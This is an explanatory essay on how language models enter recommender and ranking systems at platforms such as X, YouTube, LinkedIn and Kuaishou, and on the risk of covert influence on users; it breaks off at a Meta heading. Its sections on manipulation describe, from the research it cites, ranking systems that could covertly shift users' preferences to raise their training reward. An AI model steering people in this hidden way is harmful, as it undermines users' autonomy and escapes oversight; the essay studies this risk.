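# Language models inside recommender and ranking systems, and the risk of unnoticed influence

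## How ranking works and what unnoticed influence means

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or advertisements, for a particular person. Search engines do similar work in response to a query. There are far more items than anyone can look at. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced algorithmic ranking, its users missed 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. For most of their history, these systems learned mainly from records of people's behaviour. Companies are now replacing parts of them with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The switch can change which items people see, and through that what they buy, read or believe, possibly without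 anyone noticing.

### From a request to a feed

When a person opens a feed, the platform has to cut a pool of up to millions of items down to a short sequence without a noticeable delay. Laura Edelson and her co-authors compared five social media platforms for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found that all of them do this in much the same stages.

Candidate retrieval comes first and narrows the pool to some hundreds or thousands of items. It draws on accounts the person follows, items that friends reacted to, and items from strangers that resemble what the person watched before. This step only has to select items, so it can use quick, rough methods. Later stages work only with the items it selects, so they can't recover any it misses.

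A ranking model then scores every candidate, usually by predicting how the person will react to it. Filters remove items that break the platform's rules or that the person has already seen. Narayanan notes, in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on Twitter's code, that platforms increasingly move borderline posts down the list silently instead of deleting them.

In the last step, mixing, the platform mostly follows the scores, but it spreads the feed across authors and topics, inserts advertisements and its own notices, and sometimes lifts chosen items. Leaked TikTok documents cited by Edelson and her co-authors describe a practice called "heating", in which staff push a video into the feed until it reaches a certain number of views. Some systems also use a reranker, a later model that reorders a ranked short list.

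### The scoring formula

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms. They report that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The core of the calculation is typically a weighted sum:

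score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum includes every action the platform counts. A ranking model estimates the probability that this person will take each action on this item, and the company's engineers set the weights.

Suppose a platform counts three actions. It gives a like a weight of 1, a reply a weight of 10, and a click on "not interested" a weight of −50. Two posts compete for the top of the feed, with these predicted probabilities:

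| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.20 |

Post B goes first, although the person is twice as likely to like post A. If the engineers now raise the weight of a like from 1 to 4, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.35, so A goes first even though neither the posts nor the person changed. A new ranking model can also flip the order under the original weights. If it put the chance of a reply to B at 0.009 instead of 0.02, B would score 0.09, just behind A. A published list of weights would not reveal this change, because the new model changes only the probabilities.

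Real weights can be just as lopsided. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, includes a reading of the formula by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. By Allen's reading, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75 retweets. Twitter had already updated the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote about the formula.

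Facebook once weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects that the new weights favoured posts that start arguments, though he adds that nobody can know without more internal documents.

The weighted sum is the core of a full ranking function, which often has hundreds of other terms and adjustments, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Most platforms give substantial weight to scores for an item's quality, and five of the seven at the workshop also used surveys about single items ("is this post worth your time?"). In 2026, xAI's *X algorithm*, the public description of the feed on X (formerly Twitter), still described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, although the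 predictions now come from a network based on Grok, xAI's language model.

Ranking systems are poor at predicting what any one person will engage with. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent. Narayanan argues that ranking is powerful in the aggregate, because the systems are good at finding posts that will spread widely and at matching niche material to the few people who want it. Ranking may therefore have a tiny influence on each user and still matter across millions of them.

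### What a language model adds

A ranking model trained only on clicks estimates how a person will react to a post from how similar people reacted to similar posts, and that similarity can be purely numerical. The Netflix Prize, a contest that began in 2006, gave researchers 100 million film ratings. The leading entries broke the table of users and films down into hidden attributes, a technique that can recover something like genres with no information about what the films contain. Many later systems represent each user and item as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that marks a point in space, with similar items close together. Such calculations involve no common sense. According to Narayanan, advertisements with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus spread because a tiny share of people clicked on them and the advertising systems counted that as success, regardless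 of how everyone else reacted.

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing, and then usually adjust using people's ratings of its answers. It can process the words of a post that nobody has clicked on yet, label the post as sarcastic or misleading, or apply a written instruction to put calmer posts first. It also brings into the ranking associations and leanings from its training, which no user of the platform put there. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that the training text includes examples of manipulation, in novels for instance, and that training for human approval may reward outputs that win approval by any available means. Their point about approval is an argument about incentives and does not establish that a language model inside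 a feed behaves this way.

In practice, the two kinds of system overlap. Older systems already used some content scores, such as the likelihood that a post is hate speech. Engineers who put a language model into a recommender may train it further on clicks. They sometimes first give each item a semantic ID, a short code that the model can treat as a word.

### Covert influence and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. An influence is covert when people are unaware of it and could not easily notice it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. Hardly anyone thinks about a feed's ranking while scrolling, but inattention alone does not make the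 ranking's influence covert if a moment's checking would expose it.

The definition separates manipulation from two open forms of influence. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can weigh, while coercion leaves a person only one reasonable option. Nudges, which change the setting in which people choose, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label is a nudge that informs people openly. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative to put healthy dishes at eye level in a cafeteria, since this works outside awareness and uses a bias in how people choose, though they allow that the benefit might justify it. A ranked feed resembles that cafeteria because everything may still be available somewhere, but an item's position strongly affects whether people choose it.

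Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one of his cases, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. The guilt trip is obvious, and she cancels. In another, Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's ranking favours posts that stir emotion and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away from the feed more resentful of the media and the Left.

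Klenk argues, without relying on such cases, that hiddenness should not define manipulation. If it did, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would stop being a manipulator the moment the buyer saw through him. Whether the salesman had manipulated the buyer would depend on how alert the buyer was, and policy would drift toward educating the public and away from restraining manipulators. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons for doing so.

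Susser and colleagues answer that the open cases are usually attempts at hidden influence that failed to stay hidden. That answer fits the guilt trip badly, because the father never tries to hide anything. In ranking, a sufficiently clear notice about how a feed works would end the manipulation on the hidden-influence view, but it might change nothing on Klenk's view, as Marianne's case suggests. Some researchers still use the hidden-influence view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see.

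Both philosophical accounts assume a manipulator with aims, but a ranking model may have none. Carroll and colleagues address manipulation that no designer intended and describe it along four axes.

- An incentive exists when changing a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would raise the reward that the system receives in training. In a causal diagram, a path then runs from the system's recommendations, through the user's later state, to later rewards. A longer horizon opens more room for this. No single recommendation can make someone addicted, but a system that optimises over many steps could gain from a gradual preference shift, a change in what a person wants that the system's own output causes.
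- Intent means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. The term separates a systematic pattern from an accident. It makes no claim about machine minds, and it does not relieve designers of responsibility.
- Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change them.
- Harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and someone has to judge which changes count as bad.

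Each axis has problems. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it because it lacks the data or training. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies incentives, intent and covertness to the European ban on purposefully manipulative techniques. It treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that is sometimes counterproductive.

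"Covert influence" is a weaker claim than "manipulation" and easier to apply to software, because it requires neither a manipulator nor any damage. It means that something affected a person's choices or beliefs, and that the person did not know and could not easily have found out.

Influence is not a harm in itself, since every ranking influences the people who use it. Carroll and colleagues observe that a program that orders mathematics exercises would be useless if it did not change its students' beliefs. Anyone who calls a ranking harmful therefore has to say which other ranking it is worse than. Even a chronological feed favours some authors over others. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. They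 caution that the ordinary ranking included quality scores, so the result does not show that ranking by engagement alone reduces views of untrustworthy sources.

### Who fails to notice

Users, outside observers, or the platform itself may not notice a ranking's influence, and some of them may know about it when others don't. For example, Facebook's staff knew in 2019 that viral posts carried more misinformation, but much of what the public knows about the ranking weights behind those posts comes from internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

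Users see only the items shown to them, not the ones ranked too low to appear. Someone who finds post B at the top of the feed cannot tell whether likes or replies put it there, or whether last week's model would have put post A first. Asking people whether a system changed them is not a reliable way to find out. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may be wrong about how the system works, and that the question itself may prompt a yes. People may also be only partly aware of how a feed works, knowing that it is personalised but not how the company trained the model or what it rewards.

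Outsiders such as researchers, journalists and regulators lack access to the most important parts of a ranking system. For privacy reasons, Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them. The weights were also missing from the code until the company published them separately. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) traced a later release backwards from its output and found that the components that determine which posts appear, and in what order, were opaque or visible only as interfaces. Where language models' labels replace classifiers that an auditor could inspect, the auditor also needs the prompts and the stored outputs. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 studies and notes that platforms routinely run controlled experiments on their users but restrict outsiders' access to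 the findings.

The platform may miss the effect even though it has the data. It relies mainly on A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a system and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues say a launch test usually lasts one to two weeks. Typical experiments seldom detect an effect of ranking changes on satisfaction, well-being or polarisation. The effects may be small, or the tests may be too short and too noisy to find them.

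To measure the accumulated effect of its changes, a company can keep a holdout group of users on an old version. These longer comparisons sometimes reverse the early result. Facebook, for example, removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

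Even a test that ran for years would miss some effects. An A/B test is reliable only if what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. Narayanan argues that if a ranking damages public debate, both groups are affected, so comparing them may show no difference.

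## Where a language model can enter a ranking system

A language model in a ranking system may pick the items itself or finish its work long before anyone opens the feed. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) divide the field into systems where the language model produces the recommendations and systems where it helps a conventional recommender, for instance by encoding text or adding training data. Research on both is growing fast. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) counted 4 papers at leading conferences in 2023, 40 in 2025 and 39 more by May 2026.

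The table lists seven entry points, roughly in order of how directly they determine what a person sees. The agent comes last because it can rewrite the ranking for everyone, although it never handles an individual feed.

| Entry point | What goes in | What comes out | Does it run when a feed loads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content annotation | An item's text and an instruction | A stored label or score | Usually not |
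| Embedding | Text, sometimes with pictures and sound | A stored list of numbers | Usually not |
| Training labels and simulated reactions | Items, histories and an instruction | Training examples for another model | No |
| Borrowed architecture | A history of items and reactions | Predicted reactions | Yes, but without any training on text |
| Prompted reranker | An instruction, a history and a short list | A new order, or a score for each item | Yes |
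| Generative recommender | A history, mostly written as codes | The codes of the next item | Yes |
| Engineering agent | Code, metrics and past experiments | A changed ranking system | No |

### Content annotations

To annotate content, the model receives an item's text and a written question about it, and returns a topic, tone or quality score. The platform stores the answer with the item. Ranking code can then use it like any other input, for example as a quality term in the scoring formula.

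Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, used annotations of this kind to study YouTube and measured their accuracy. One prompt scored each video's politics from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and the scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Another prompt was used to flag conspiratorial or extreme videos. In a sample of 300 videos labelled by people, it flagged 88 per cent of those labelled problematic, but only 62 per cent of the videos it flagged had that label. If a platform demoted every flagged video, about 38 of every 100 demotions would be mistakes on a similar mix of videos. The human labels are themselves shaky, since the two annotators agreed only moderately before a third person settled their differences.

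Language models can annotate people as well as items. Some of the systems that Park and colleagues reviewed turn a person's history into a written profile of liked and disliked genres, which the recommender then uses as input.

Someone reading the ranking code would find a quality field and its weight, but couldn't tell from them that a language model filled in the field, which model it was, or how the prompt defined quality. The engineers who run the labelling know all this, but users see neither the label nor the prompt.

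### Embeddings

A recommender trained on clicks places two videos close together if the same people watched them, while one that uses a pretrained text model does so if the model represents their descriptions as similar in meaning. The difference matters most in candidate retrieval, which often picks the items closest to a person's history.

In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023), Rajput, Mehta and colleagues joined each product's title, price, brand and category into a sentence, and a pretrained text encoder called Sentence-T5 turned the sentence into 768 numbers. OneRec, a recommender built by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, does something similar with videos. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a pretrained model for text and images processes each video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover picture and five frames. Further training moves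 the embeddings of videos that attract the same users closer together, so the final embeddings reflect similarity in both content and audience.

People can easily credit language models with gains that the models did not produce. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes a recommender on the website of the software company Autodesk that can use embeddings from a language model. The paper reports a randomised live test, but that test split traffic evenly between fixed business rules and learned retrieval. The language model's embeddings had been tested only offline, and the company still planned to test them live.

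Reading a list of 768 numbers doesn't reveal where it came from, but engineers can look up which model produced it. If they replace that model, different items become neighbours, even though the scoring formula and its weights stay the same.

### Training labels and simulated reactions

A language model can also supply training data for another model, which helps with new items that have no clicks yet. In one method Park and colleagues describe, the language model receives a person's history and two items that nobody has interacted with. It picks the one that suits the person better, and engineers add this choice to the training data as if it were a real interaction.

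Other methods alter the record of what people did. Wang and colleagues describe LLM4DSR, which looks for interactions that seem to be noise, such as accidental clicks, and replaces them with items that a language model suggests. Another system, LoRec, has a language model estimate how likely each account is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious accounts less weight in training.

A language model can influence a ranking system without being part of the finished product. Suppose a team has a large language model grade a million posts for usefulness, trains a small, fast model to reproduce the grades, and deploys only the small model. When a person opens the feed, the platform sends no prompt to the language model and logs no answer from it, and the small model's file looks like any other small model's. Yet if the large model graded formal prose generously, the small one probably does too.

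The training data is the best place to look for this influence, if the team recorded which grades came from the language model. Someone could then retrain the small model without those grades and compare the two rankings. Without that record, it would be hard to tell whether a preference for formal prose came from the language model, users' clicks or the choice of posts.

In one real case, OneRec's engineers attached Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to the component that compresses videos while they were training it. They used Llama 3 to predict each video's caption from the compressed version, and training used the errors to correct the compression where it had lost meaning. Llama 3 has no role after that, so even a complete copy of the software that serves the feed would not contain it, although it helped determine which videos the system treats as alike.

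### Borrowed architecture and pretrained text models

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a sequence by calculating how much each element should draw on the others. The elements don't have to be words, so engineers can take the same design, set its parameters to random numbers and train it only on people's reactions.

Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, did this at Meta with a modified transformer called HSTU. The model receives a person's history as an alternating sequence of items and actions, such as a video, a like, another video, a skip. The sequence ends with a new item, and the model predicts what the person will do with it:

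P(next action | item 1, action 1, item 2, action 2, …, new item)

Predictions of this kind go into the weighted sum that ranks a feed. A standard transformer scales its attention weights to add up to one, which obscures how many related items a person has engaged with. HSTU, a transformer adapted for this task, leaves out the scaling because that number is a good sign of how strong an interest is.

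In live A/B tests, the HSTU ranker raised the platform's main engagement measure by 12.4 per cent and its main consumption measure by 4.4 per cent over the existing ranker. The gains came from behavioural data. In Zhai and colleagues' offline tests of the retrieval stage, a version that used only the items' content placed the right item in its top 100 in 11.6 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for the best version and 29.0 per cent for the older system.

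A transformer trained only on reactions has no text in its training data, so it cannot have absorbed a view of a political party from news articles or a brand's reputation from reviews. It may still rank inflammatory posts highly if people react to them, so the risks to look for are in the reactions and in how the company rewards them.

A pretrained text model has those same risks, along with associations it learned from text, which later training on clicks may not remove. If several platforms build on the same model, they may all inherit the same leanings.

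*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at YouTube on how much text training contributes to recommendations. The researchers trained four versions of one model to predict the next video a person would watch. Two started from random numbers and two from Gemini, Google's pretrained language model. One version in each pair also had an extra stage of training on watch histories and on video titles, descriptions and captions. The table shows how often each version's top ten predictions included the right video.

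| Starting point | Without the extra stage | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 19% | 27% |
| Pretrained Gemini | 23% | 28% |

Starting from Gemini rather than random numbers raised accuracy by four percentage points without the extra training stage, but by only one point with it. He et al. suspect that the advantage comes either from Gemini's knowledge of language or from a general skill at handling sequences, and leave the question open. The extra stage also included text, so even the version that started from random numbers learned something from words. The table measures only accuracy, and a model could gain little accuracy from its text training but still carry over associations from it. Gemini could still write ordinary text after the extra stage, so some of what it had learned survived.

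OneRec falls between the two types. Its makers describe it as not yet integrated with language models, and the part that picks videos learned from reactions. But that part picks from codes that a pretrained model helped create. Whether a language model is involved is therefore a separate question for each component.

Users and outside researchers cannot tell the two types apart by looking at a feed, and a diagram of the network may look the same for both. The training records would distinguish them, because they show whether the model started from random weights or from those of a pretrained model. A company's statement that its feed is "based on" a language model could describe either type.

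### Reranking from a prompt

A prompted reranker receives its task in words. Ghasemian and colleagues used one to reorder the 30 videos that YouTube recommended in its sidebar. Its prompt contained an instruction, summaries of the ten videos a person had just watched, and summaries of the 30 sidebar videos, each at most 150 words long.

One version of the instruction asked only for a good match with the viewing history. The other also asked for a wider range of topics and political views, and told the model to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos. The researchers tried both on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, using 9,848 short stretches of viewing from 97 people in the United States. They replayed these histories, so no viewer saw the new order. Under the first instruction, two of the models moved problematic videos up for people who had already watched such material, but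 the third did not. Predicting how such a ranker will behave therefore requires knowing which model it uses as well as the prompt.

LinkedIn's researchers tried to replace the ranking model itself with a language model. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) describes a model with 150 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers started with Mixtral, an openly available language model, and trained it further on LinkedIn's records. In their sample prompt, a software engineer has applied for one job and looked at another, and the model must predict whether the engineer will apply for a third. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers determine the third job's score.

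The sample prompt also includes an instruction to give 30 per cent weight to the fit between the profile and the job and 70 per cent to the person's past activity. The usual scoring formula would apply these weights exactly, by multiplication, but nothing ensures that a language model will keep to proportions written in its prompt.

Sanjabi and Firooz report that the model matched or beat LinkedIn's production models on more than 30 prediction tasks. These were offline comparisons of a pre-production model, so they show how well it predicts past behaviour but not how it would affect a live feed. Its lead was largest for members with few recorded interactions. For these members, its predictions must rely more on the text of the profile and the job, and on what it learned in pretraining.

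Anyone allowed to read a prompt can understand it more easily than a table of learned numbers. An auditor with the prompt, the exact model and the stored inputs could rerun a ranking and test how changing an instruction affects it. The prompt is also easy to edit. The 360Brew paper lists as an advantage that product designers can set up new ranking tasks with simple prompts. A prompt edit may require no new training or other code changes, and the people whose feeds it reorders see only the result.

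### Generating the next item

A generative recommender produces the next item directly, much as a chatbot produces the next word, rather than scoring a list of candidates. Every item therefore needs a name, but a separate word for each of a billion videos would make the vocabulary unmanageable. Rajput and colleagues' system, TIGER, instead gives each item a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes from a small vocabulary.

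The codes come from residual quantisation. A neural network first compresses an item's content embedding into a shorter vector, z. The procedure also uses K codebooks, which are numbered lists of vectors that the system learns in training.

1. Call the vector to be described the residual, and begin with r₁ = z.
2. At level k, find the vector in codebook k that is closest to rₖ. Its number in the list is the code cₖ, and the vector itself is eₖ.
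3. Subtract it to get what is left over: rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − eₖ. Pass this remainder to the next codebook.
4. After K levels, the item's semantic ID is (c₁, c₂, …, c_K). The chosen vectors add up to an approximation of z.

Suppose an invented item is described by only two numbers, z = (7.3, 2.1). The closest vector in the first codebook is number 12, (8, 2), and subtracting it leaves (−0.7, 0.1). The closest vector to that remainder in the second codebook is number 5, (−1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0.3, 0.1). The closest vector to this new remainder in the third codebook is number 200, (0.3, 0). The item's ID is therefore (12, 5, 200), and the three vectors add up to (7.3, 2), close to the original.

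The first code is coarse and the later ones refine it. When Rajput and colleagues allowed only four values for the first code on a set of Amazon beauty products, one value covered most of the hair products and another covered mostly makeup and skin care. *When Do Pretrained Audio Representations Help Music Recommendation?* (2026) calls the number of values per code the width and the number of codes the depth. TIGER's main version uses three codes of 256 values each, which gives about 16.8 million possible IDs (256 × 256 × 256) from only 768 code words. If two items get the same three codes, a fourth number distinguishes them. OneRec uses three codes of 8,192 values each, enough for about 550 billion IDs.

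Reducing an item to a few codes loses information. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites earlier work that found this step substantially changes which items are closest neighbours. A video may therefore have different neighbours than its embedding would have given it.

To recommend, the model takes the codes of the items in a person's history, h, and predicts the next item's codes one at a time. The probability of an item is the product of the probabilities of its codes:

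P(item | h) = P(c₁ | h) × P(c₂ | h, c₁) × … × P(c_K | h, c₁, …, c_K₋₁)

If the three codes of a video have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the video's probability is their product, 0.001. Training raises this product for items that people chose. These systems typically use beam search to find good candidates without checking every possible ID. Beam search keeps the most likely beginnings at each level and drops the rest, so it can exclude a good item early. A video whose codes have probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.0081, about eight times as much as the first video, but a narrow search would discard it for its improbable first code before reaching the other two.

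The model can also generate codes that belong to no item. This happened in about 0.1 to 1.6 per cent of TIGER's top-ten predictions. In OneRec, one kind of further training raised the share of invalid codes above half, until the engineers added a reward for valid ones. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes an efficient way to restrict a generator to permitted codes. The platform can then also include or exclude items by changing the list of permitted codes.

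#### What the tests found

TIGER's results come from offline tests on Amazon reviews written between 1996 and 2014. For beauty products, the item a person reviewed next was among TIGER's top five recommendations in 4.5 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent for the best earlier methods. When random codes replaced the semantic ones, the figure fell to 3.0 per cent, so the codes' meaning helped.

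Kuaishou tested OneRec live for a week with 5 per cent of its traffic. On its own, the generator roughly matched the older multi-stage system on time spent in the app, but likes fell by 2.0 per cent in the main app and 2.6 per cent in a lighter version of it. The most successful version still had a ranking step, in which a second model scored the generated videos and chose among them. With that step, time spent rose by 0.54 per cent in the main app and 1.24 per cent in the lighter one, and likes rose too.

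He and colleagues report live results for PLUM, YouTube's candidate generator, which starts from Gemini. They added PLUM's candidates to the existing pool and gave the comparison group an equal number of extra candidates from the best older model, so that a larger pool could not explain the difference. Views rose by 0.80 per cent for long videos and 0.39 per cent for Shorts, YouTube's short videos. PLUM also recommended a wider range of videos. The number of different videos that made up 95 per cent of its recommendations was 2.6 times the older model's number for long videos and 13 times for Shorts.

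Generators have a mixed record with new videos, although in principle a new item gets meaningful codes from its content before anyone has clicked on it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that views of new videos fell by 44.7 per cent in Kuaishou's main app and 36.7 per cent in its lighter one, while time spent and other engagement rose. A later design, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), gives new videos their own generating component and a fixed quota. In a seven-day test on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, its measure for new videos was 2.09 per cent higher than with single-component OneRec, and usage time per device was 0.37 per cent higher. Generated candidates made up 57 per cent of what people saw in that system, though separate ranking and reranking stages still followed the generator.

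Newer systems add a slower model that infers what a person may want. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day live test in part of Kuaishou's local-services section, with 5 per cent of traffic in each group. The slower model's suggestions raised revenue, and the gains were largest when the system used them both directly and to aid the fast generator.

#### Where a generator's policy is kept

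The weights in a scoring formula are written down somewhere, even if the company keeps them secret, but a generator's priorities may be set only in training. OneRec's engineers noticed that, without filters, it showed more clips from viral content farms, accounts that mostly repost and recut other people's videos. They changed the training to reduce the reward for these clips whenever their share went above a chosen level, and their exposure fell by 9.59 per cent. Once the generator has learned to show fewer of them, the serving software needs no rule against them, so someone who reads only that software would miss the policy.

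Reasoning can be just as hard to find. *TGR* (2026) describes a system built at the Chinese company Tencent, in which a reasoning model works out a user's likely interests before the request arrives and passes them to the generator as semantic IDs. These IDs are codes, so the generator receives no written argument that anyone could inspect.

Users can sometimes see part of the model's work. *PushDualGen* (2026) uses a small pretrained Qwen model to choose a video for a phone notification and write the notification's text. Kuaishou tested it for 14 days on traffic covering about 150 million users, half of them on the older service. Recipients could read the text but could not see which other videos the model might have chosen.

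### Agents that change the ranking

A language model agent can also do engineering work on the ranking system. It receives code, performance measures and the results of earlier experiments. It then proposes a change, for instance to the network or the reward, writes the code and tests it.

YouTube has used agents this way on the model that ranks videos on its watch page. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes two loops. In the fast one, agents try out ideas offline and keep those that do well on measures that take little computation. In the slow one, live A/B tests compare the surviving ideas on the company's main business metrics. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 per cent of the changes that people had launched on the page in the previous six months, judged by a YouTube-wide measure, and 73 per cent, judged by a measure for that page alone.

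Other evidence is weaker. *A/B Agent* (2026) tests its agent on a benchmark of 310 past ranking strategies from an online shop. *RecSys Factory* (2026), whose agents may act only at fixed decision points, covers 78 days of use in three business lines and states the limits of its results. The result for one line is a set of ranges across user groups, without confidence intervals. Another is based on 20 trial variations, and the third on a single session.

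An agent that is free to try anything also wastes effort. *RecHarness* (2026) argues that every trial is resource-intensive and noisy, so in its system a statistical procedure chooses the kind of change to explore and the language model fills in only the details. Noise also lets more useless changes through as agents run more trials. If a test passes 5 per cent of useless changes, an agent that tries a hundred of them will have about five accepted by luck. *AutoLR* (2026) studies what happens when a change accepted offline becomes the baseline for the next experiment, which can carry one lucky result into every later experiment.

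The finished ranking system may contain no language model. At YouTube, the agents improve a conventional neural network, and inspecting that network would not show whether a person or an agent chose its reward. But according to *AutoLR*, Google's system keeps a journal of its experiments, which the company's own staff could use to trace a change back to the agent that proposed it.

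## How platforms have brought language models in step by step

X has the most complete public record because it has published code for its feed several times since 2023. Meta keeps its ranking code private, but its executives describe changes to investors every quarter. YouTube, LinkedIn and Kuaishou have written research papers. Companies choose which results to release, so these documents are better evidence of which systems are running than of how well they work.

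### X

The code that Twitter published in March 2023 relied on hand-engineered features, which are inputs that engineers define, such as how often a person has replied to a particular author. It had hundreds of them, according to helloai's newsletter post *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. The 2025 version of the code already contained annotations by Grok. The company updated the public code so rarely that Social Media Today wrote that it had never done so. The same outlet reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, said the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025.

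PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* dates the release of the matching code to 20 January 2026. According to the code's documentation, engineers had removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* notes that this departs from the usual practice of tuning by hand.

xAI's description from May 2026 shows how the parts fit together. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the person follows. A second component, Phoenix, finds posts by strangers. One network turns the person's history into an embedding, another does the same for every post, and Phoenix takes the posts whose embeddings match the person's best. A transformer, also part of Phoenix, then predicts 15 reactions to each candidate, from a like to a report. The weighted sum turns the predictions into a score, and further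 code lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts those of strangers' posts.

xAI calls this ranker a "Grok-based transformer", which sounds like a chatbot that reads posts and picks the good ones. The same document gives the phrase a narrower meaning. Engineers ported the transformer's implementation from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released openly, and adapted it to learn what is relevant from people's engagement history. An implementation is the code for a network, and it can run without anything that the original network learned from text. The description mentions no step in which the ranker processes a post's words. That makes it look much more like Meta's HSTU, which borrowed a design and learned from behaviour, than like LinkedIn's 360Brew, which started from a trained language model. But xAI does not state outright whether training began from random numbers.

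Language models have a clearer role in labelling X's posts. The May release added Grox, a content-understanding service with classifiers and embedding models that detects spam, sorts posts into categories and helps enforce the platform's rules. These labels are therefore a better place to start looking for opinions that Grok absorbed from its training text than the ranker that carries Grok's name.

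The ranker is also unusual in that it scores each post using the person's history but without comparing the post with the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whatever else is in the pool, so X can store the score and reuse it.

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A much fuller release followed on 13 August. It included the working weights for each reaction, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), and the filters for problematic content, which Pensler also describes in *Auf GitHub*. Antipov reported that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like. In September SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, still listed the repository as the algorithm that powers the feed.

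In October Musk announced two more changes, meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The most detailed account of the later releases is ThePeterMick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), a thread from early December by an X user who read the code with the help of an AI model. Because it is one person's reading, it deserves more caution than the company's documentation.

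According to the thread, X added labels on 19 November for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, but left them switched off. A Grok-based check attaches the labels. Since the early December release, the system has looked them up for the top 200 candidates when it builds a feed. According to the code's description, predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post labelled as reply bait. The public code lacks one last switch, so the thread's author could not confirm that the rule is active, though he thinks it probably is.

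A single label of this kind could reverse the order of two posts. In the earlier example, post B beat post A by 0.20 to 0.10, and B's score consisted of 0.05 for likes, 0.20 for replies and −0.05 for "not interested". If a language model labels B as reply bait and the ranking drops the reply term, B's score falls to zero and A goes first, even though the predictions and the published weights have not changed.

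The December code also contains many hand-written rules, despite the announcement in January. One rule tests new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to strangers at around the sixteenth place in the feed, and the latest release limits this trial to people who read the post's language. Another rule, still switched off, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if it drew more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. Either X's engineers have brought rules back since January, or the earlier releases left them out.

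### Meta

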